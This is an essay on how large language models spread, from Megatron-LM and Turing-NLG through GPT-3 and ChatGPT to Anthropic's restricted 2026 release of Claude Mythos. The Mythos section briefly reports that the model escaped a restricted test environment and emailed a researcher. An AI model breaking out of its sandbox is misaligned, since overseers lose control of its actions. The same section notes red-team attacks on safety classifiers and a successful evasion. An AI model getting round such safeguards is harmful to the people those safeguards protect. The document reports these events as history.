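Nvidia sells the graphics processors that many laboratories use for training, so it had a commercial interest in showing that very large models were practical. Its Megatron-LM project trained a GPT-2-style model with more than five times GPT-2's parameters and a BERT-style model with 3.9 billion. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) cites BERT and GPT-2 together as examples of the ever larger models that plentiful data and computing power allow. A later revision adds that larger models are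 "dramatically more useful" and cites T5 as part of the evidence.

They wanted to overcome the limit that memory placed on model size. During training, a chip has to store each parameter along with several other numbers used to update it. Microsoft later put the limit at about 1.3 billion parameters for a chip with 32 gigabytes of memory, so the full GPT-2 was slightly too large to train on one.

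Nvidia divided every layer of the network among several chips. One part of a layer multiplies its input X by a table of parameters A and passes each result through a curved function called GeLU:

Y = GeLU(XA)

Suppose two chips share this work. If each holds half of the table's rows, each can compute only part of every sum. The chips then have to exchange their parts before applying GeLU, because GeLU of a sum differs from the sum of two GeLUs. If each chip holds half of the columns instead, it gets complete results for its half and can apply GeLU by itself:

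A = [A₁, A₂], so Y = [GeLU(XA₁), GeLU(XA₂)]

Nvidia split the next table by rows, and the chips added up their results once at the end. The company spread each copy of the largest model over 8 chips and ran 64 copies at once, each on different text. The 512 chips reached 76% of the speed that perfect coordination would have given.

Nvidia's larger model scored 66.5% on LAMBADA, compared with GPT-2's 63.2%. OpenAI had used a filter that raised GPT-2's score from 52.7%, and Nvidia did not use one, so the like-for-like gain was about 14 points. But models with BERT's design got worse as Nvidia enlarged them, until its researchers rearranged the normalisation steps.

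Nvidia also trained a model larger than GPT-2 partly on data that others had produced in reaction to the staged release. Its 174 gigabytes of training text included the Grover team's news articles and the Brown students' OpenWebText. Nvidia could have found other text, so this hardly proves that it needed the dispute over GPT-2.

Google, by contrast, scaled up its T5 model at the end of a long study of design. T5 treats every task as turning one text into another, so the same program can translate, summarise or answer questions. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) compares many designs and training methods, then combines the best choices in models of up to 11 billion parameters. It reports that the approach matched designs made for particular tasks and set records "when combined with scale". T5's design uses about twice as many parameters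 as BERT's for a network of similar depth and width, so the parameter counts in the table exaggerate its size advantage over Megatron-LM.

Microsoft was the most direct about its reasons. Its announcement post, *Turing-NLG*, begins with the success of BERT and GPT-2 and says the company was "following the trend that larger natural language models lead to better results". The post also argues that larger models reduce labelling costs, because they need fewer examples labelled by paid workers to learn a task. After training on a few thousand questions with full-sentence answers, Turing-NLG outperformed an older system that had gone through the whole set several times. Microsoft also thought it more efficient to train one large model and share it among many tasks than to train a new one for each.

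Microsoft used Nvidia's published code to help build the model, and its own memory-saving software to cut the number of chips required from 1,024 to 256. Eight months after Kevin Scott's email about how slowly Microsoft had copied BERT, the company had a model fifty times the size of that copy.

The trade press covered Turing-NLG mainly for its record size. BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Details Massive, 17-Billion Parameter Language Model* (2020) and ITPro's *Microsoft unveils 'largest ever' AI natural language model* both put its size in the headline. *Bigger is Better*, a summary in the AI newsletter The Batch, compared the field to "an arms race" in parameters, and its key insight was that more parameters, data and computing power are all better. These outlets had far fewer readers than the newspapers that covered GPT-2, but they told those readers that size mattered, which most of the early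 GPT-2 stories had not.

Microsoft offered a demonstration of Turing-NLG to a few academics for testing and feedback, and had not called the model dangerous. Fudzilla, a small technology site, nevertheless titled its article *Microsoft's Turing-NLG AI is so scary they will not let it out* (2020). A year after GPT-2, some writers apparently assumed that a model kept private must be frightening. Even this article listed the parameter counts of BERT, GPT-2, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG.

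Nvidia and Microsoft both cited GPT-2 and the openly published BERT as large models that worked well. Neither gave OpenAI's warning as a reason for building a bigger model. This suggests that GPT-2 itself did more than its staged release to spread belief in scaling, at least among engineers who already had the chips.

The warning explains less of the difference in press attention than it seems to. Fluent machine-written text was no longer new by August 2019. OpenAI had given reporters a model to try and some entertaining samples, while few people could try Turing-NLG. Elon Musk's connection with OpenAI also gave editors an easier story than Nvidia's method of splitting matrices across processors. Without the warning, GPT-2 would probably still have drawn more coverage than these models did.

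### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

GPT-3 was ten times the size of Turing-NLG, and OpenAI was getting ten thousand chips from Microsoft, about twenty times as many as Nvidia had used for Megatron-LM.

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and began giving outsiders access in June. Marcus and Davis (2020) wrote in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that "hundreds of media outlets" had covered GPT-3 by August, and argued that the program had no idea what it was talking about. So a language model could become famous without its developer refusing to release it, if it was capable enough and people could try it. But OpenAI was already well known because of GPT-2, so the 2019 warning may have helped GPT-3 indirectly.

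By Hao's account, GPT-3 excited researchers at other companies much more than it excited their executives, and leaders at both Google and Meta, then called Facebook, held back. Meta's researchers asked for similar resources and had to scrape together computing power themselves when their leaders showed no interest. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, disliked what he saw as OpenAI's bludgeon approach and expected pure scaling to reach its limits quickly. In China, Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu took more interest in large models but treated them as an addition to their existing research.

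DeepMind responded to GPT-3 sooner, within about seven months. *Is the scaling race finally on*, a forum post from 2022, notes that DeepMind's Gopher had matched or surpassed GPT-3 by December 2020, although the company did not announce it for another year. By keeping the result secret during that year, DeepMind avoided the publicity that OpenAI had drawn with GPT-2 and gave its rivals no new evidence for scaling.

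Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Ben Cottier, offers an explanation for why DeepMind and Google waited. For most developers, the main obstacle was getting enough computing power. But DeepMind and Google seem not to have realized how useful large language models were or how predictably they improved with size, even though OpenAI had published its scaling laws. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up their work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% range of one to eighteen months.

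Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the factor that most sped up the development of similar models, ahead of sponsored computing power and free software for training. This partly supports the idea that publicity spreads belief in scaling. But the publicity was about what GPT-3 could do, and it came with a detailed paper and a program that outsiders could test. A warning about GPT-2, a far weaker model, presumably had less influence on the laboratories developing those models.

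ChatGPT changed the executives' minds. OpenAI released it free to the public in November 2022, and it drew a million users in five days, according to *Battle of the boffins* (2023). The article adds that Microsoft had just invested $10 billion in OpenAI, ten times its 2019 commitment, and that Baidu reportedly planned to add a chatbot to its search engine. *The race of the AI labs heats up*, another version of the article in The Economist, also says that Google had reportedly declared a "code red" because ChatGPT might strengthen Microsoft's search engine.

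Hao describes a similar rush, in which Google merged its two AI laboratories to build a competitor, Mark Zuckerberg committed Meta to the race, and Chinese investors began paying for enormous models once they saw how to recover the money. She concludes that even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors did not put "unqualified sums into scaling" until after ChatGPT.

The word "unqualified" matters because some companies were already spending a lot. Microsoft and Nvidia announced a model with 530 billion parameters in October 2021, and Google's PaLM followed in April 2022 with 540 billion. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* names several other large models from Google, DeepMind and Facebook in the same period. Research divisions had plainly accepted that larger models were better. ChatGPT led whole companies to reorganise around that idea, which cost far more. LeCun told The Economist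 that no laboratory was more than two to six months ahead of the others. This fits this account, since they could hardly have been so close if they had all started in November 2022.

ChatGPT also promoted scaling in an unusual way, since OpenAI did not publish the model's size and most users probably neither knew nor cared how large it was. In Hao's account, the new evidence it provided was its commercial appeal. An executive who doubted the scaling laws could still be unwilling to lose customers to a rival.

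Free access doesn't fully explain the reaction to ChatGPT either. ChatGPT was far more capable than GPT-2. Releasing the full GPT-2 to everyone in February 2019 would have let more people judge it, but it would not have set off a code red at Google. ChatGPT also came out after researchers had spent several years collecting evidence for scaling, and it came from a company that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had made famous.

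### Claude Mythos

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit access to Claude Mythos Preview is the closest parallel to GPT-2's staged release, partly because some of the same people made both decisions. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the model would go to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic wrote that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It expected less careful developers to have similar models before long, and wanted defenders to find and fix the flaws first. It offered partners up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

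The announcement included evidence that outsiders could check. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and described several that maintainers had already fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

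For many flaws that were still unfixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can practically recover the document from the code, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had written them down by April. A laboratory can use this method to commit to a claim about danger without releasing details that others could misuse.

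The Decoder reports that on a test with flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. These results can be counted because an attack on software either works or fails. OpenAI had no comparable test for GPT-2 in 2019, because the harm from that model depended on how propagandists and readers behaved.

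Critics still suspected marketing. Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, wrote that "to a certain degree" he felt "we were played". He gave these reasons:

- The tests had switched off sandboxing, a protection that confines a program so that an attacker who takes it over can do little else.
- Models with public weights could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, in a simplified setting.
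- Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models.

Marcus's point about sandboxing is a fair objection to the browser tests, since an attack on a real user would have to get past more defences. It applies less to the flaws in OpenBSD and Linux. Whether the model was an incremental improvement depends on the measure. The Decoder reports that it scored 94.6% on graduate-level science questions, up from 91.3% for Opus 4.6. That is a small gain compared with the rise from 2 to 181 in working attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model calls its overall benchmark results a "striking leap". Marcus also accepted that the demonstration was a reason to improve regulation and technical defences.

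Marcus's comparison with public models resembles the 2019 complaint that anyone could copy GPT-2. It affects how much Anthropic could achieve by withholding Mythos, but it does not make the danger any smaller. Experienced maintainers had already noticed a change. The Decoder quotes the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman as saying that AI-generated security reports had been mostly worthless until "something happened a month ago". He was describing AI tools in general, so his remark supports both Anthropic's alarm and Marcus's doubt that Mythos was unique.

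*Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more broadly that readers should treat a company's release documents as advertising to customers and investors. Anthropic had a commercial interest in promoting Mythos. *Mythical monster* (2026), an article in The Economist, notes that the company's annualised revenue had just reached $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, and that partners would eventually pay five times as much for Mythos as for Opus.

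The Economist nevertheless defended the decision, writing of Dario Amodei that "this time, he might be right". Its main reasons were that the reported flaws were serious and that other companies had joined the project, including Google, which competes with Anthropic. Google would have had little reason to lend its name to a rival's publicity stunt, though it may simply have wanted early warning of flaws in its own products.

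David Bau, a computer scientist who studies the inner workings of AI models, thought withholding GPT-2 "felt like theater" because OpenAI had nothing at stake. In *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, Bau (2026) saw Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos differently. The model had already proved dangerous in the laboratory, where it escaped from a restricted test environment and emailed the researcher Sam Bowman. Anthropic was also giving up sales in a fiercely competitive market.

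That cost makes the signal more convincing than it was in 2019, though Anthropic recovered some of it through publicity and could expect high prices later. Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, and The Decoder also quotes him calling such statements "a great way to build buzz". On the technology blog Techdirt, Mike Masnick (2026) wrote that the truth lay between marketing and appropriate caution, and that people in the industry had told him the tool was useful but "not magical".

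Delaying Mythos also had a clearer purpose than delaying GPT-2. EFF's objection to the GPT-2 delay did not apply, because programmers could repair software before the wider release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. People could not check and repair the flaws as fast as the model found them, so the benefit of the head start depended partly on its length.

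Anthropic did not hold back a general release for long. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it wrote that it still lacked strong enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that had them. On 9 June it judged its safeguards strong enough and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that separate programs check each request. If one detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, the same model with some of the safeguards removed. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards without finding a general way around them, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one.

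OpenAI could not have released GPT-2 this way, because it published the weights, and anyone who has the weights can remove a filter. It also could not have withdrawn the weights once they were public. Anthropic kept its weights, so it could still cut off access, and on 12 June it had to suspend both models after the US government imposed export controls. Masnick wrote that a successful attempt to evade the safeguards had prompted the controls, and that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had alerted the government. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 returned about two weeks later.

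Critics had another reason to suspect a commercial motive for the timing. The June release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports Amodei's later statement that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February and, by waiting, had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. By October, Anthropic said that China's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about six months after the April announcement, roughly as long as it took for a full-size copy of GPT-2 to appear in 2019.

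There is little sign that the warning changed rivals' behaviour. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* that OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after the Mythos announcement, also to vetted customers only. But OpenAI had set up the access programme in February, so it may have planned a restricted release anyway.

Any effect on belief in scale is even harder to find. The leading laboratories were already spending heavily on large models, Anthropic was far better known than OpenAI had been in 2019, and Mythos was dangerous in ways that GPT-2 was not. Anthropic also did not disclose the model's size, and it attributed Mythos's hacking ability to the model's skill at coding and reasoning. Newspaper readers could learn from the warning that Mythos was powerful but, like most readers of the GPT-2 headlines, not whether its size was the reason.
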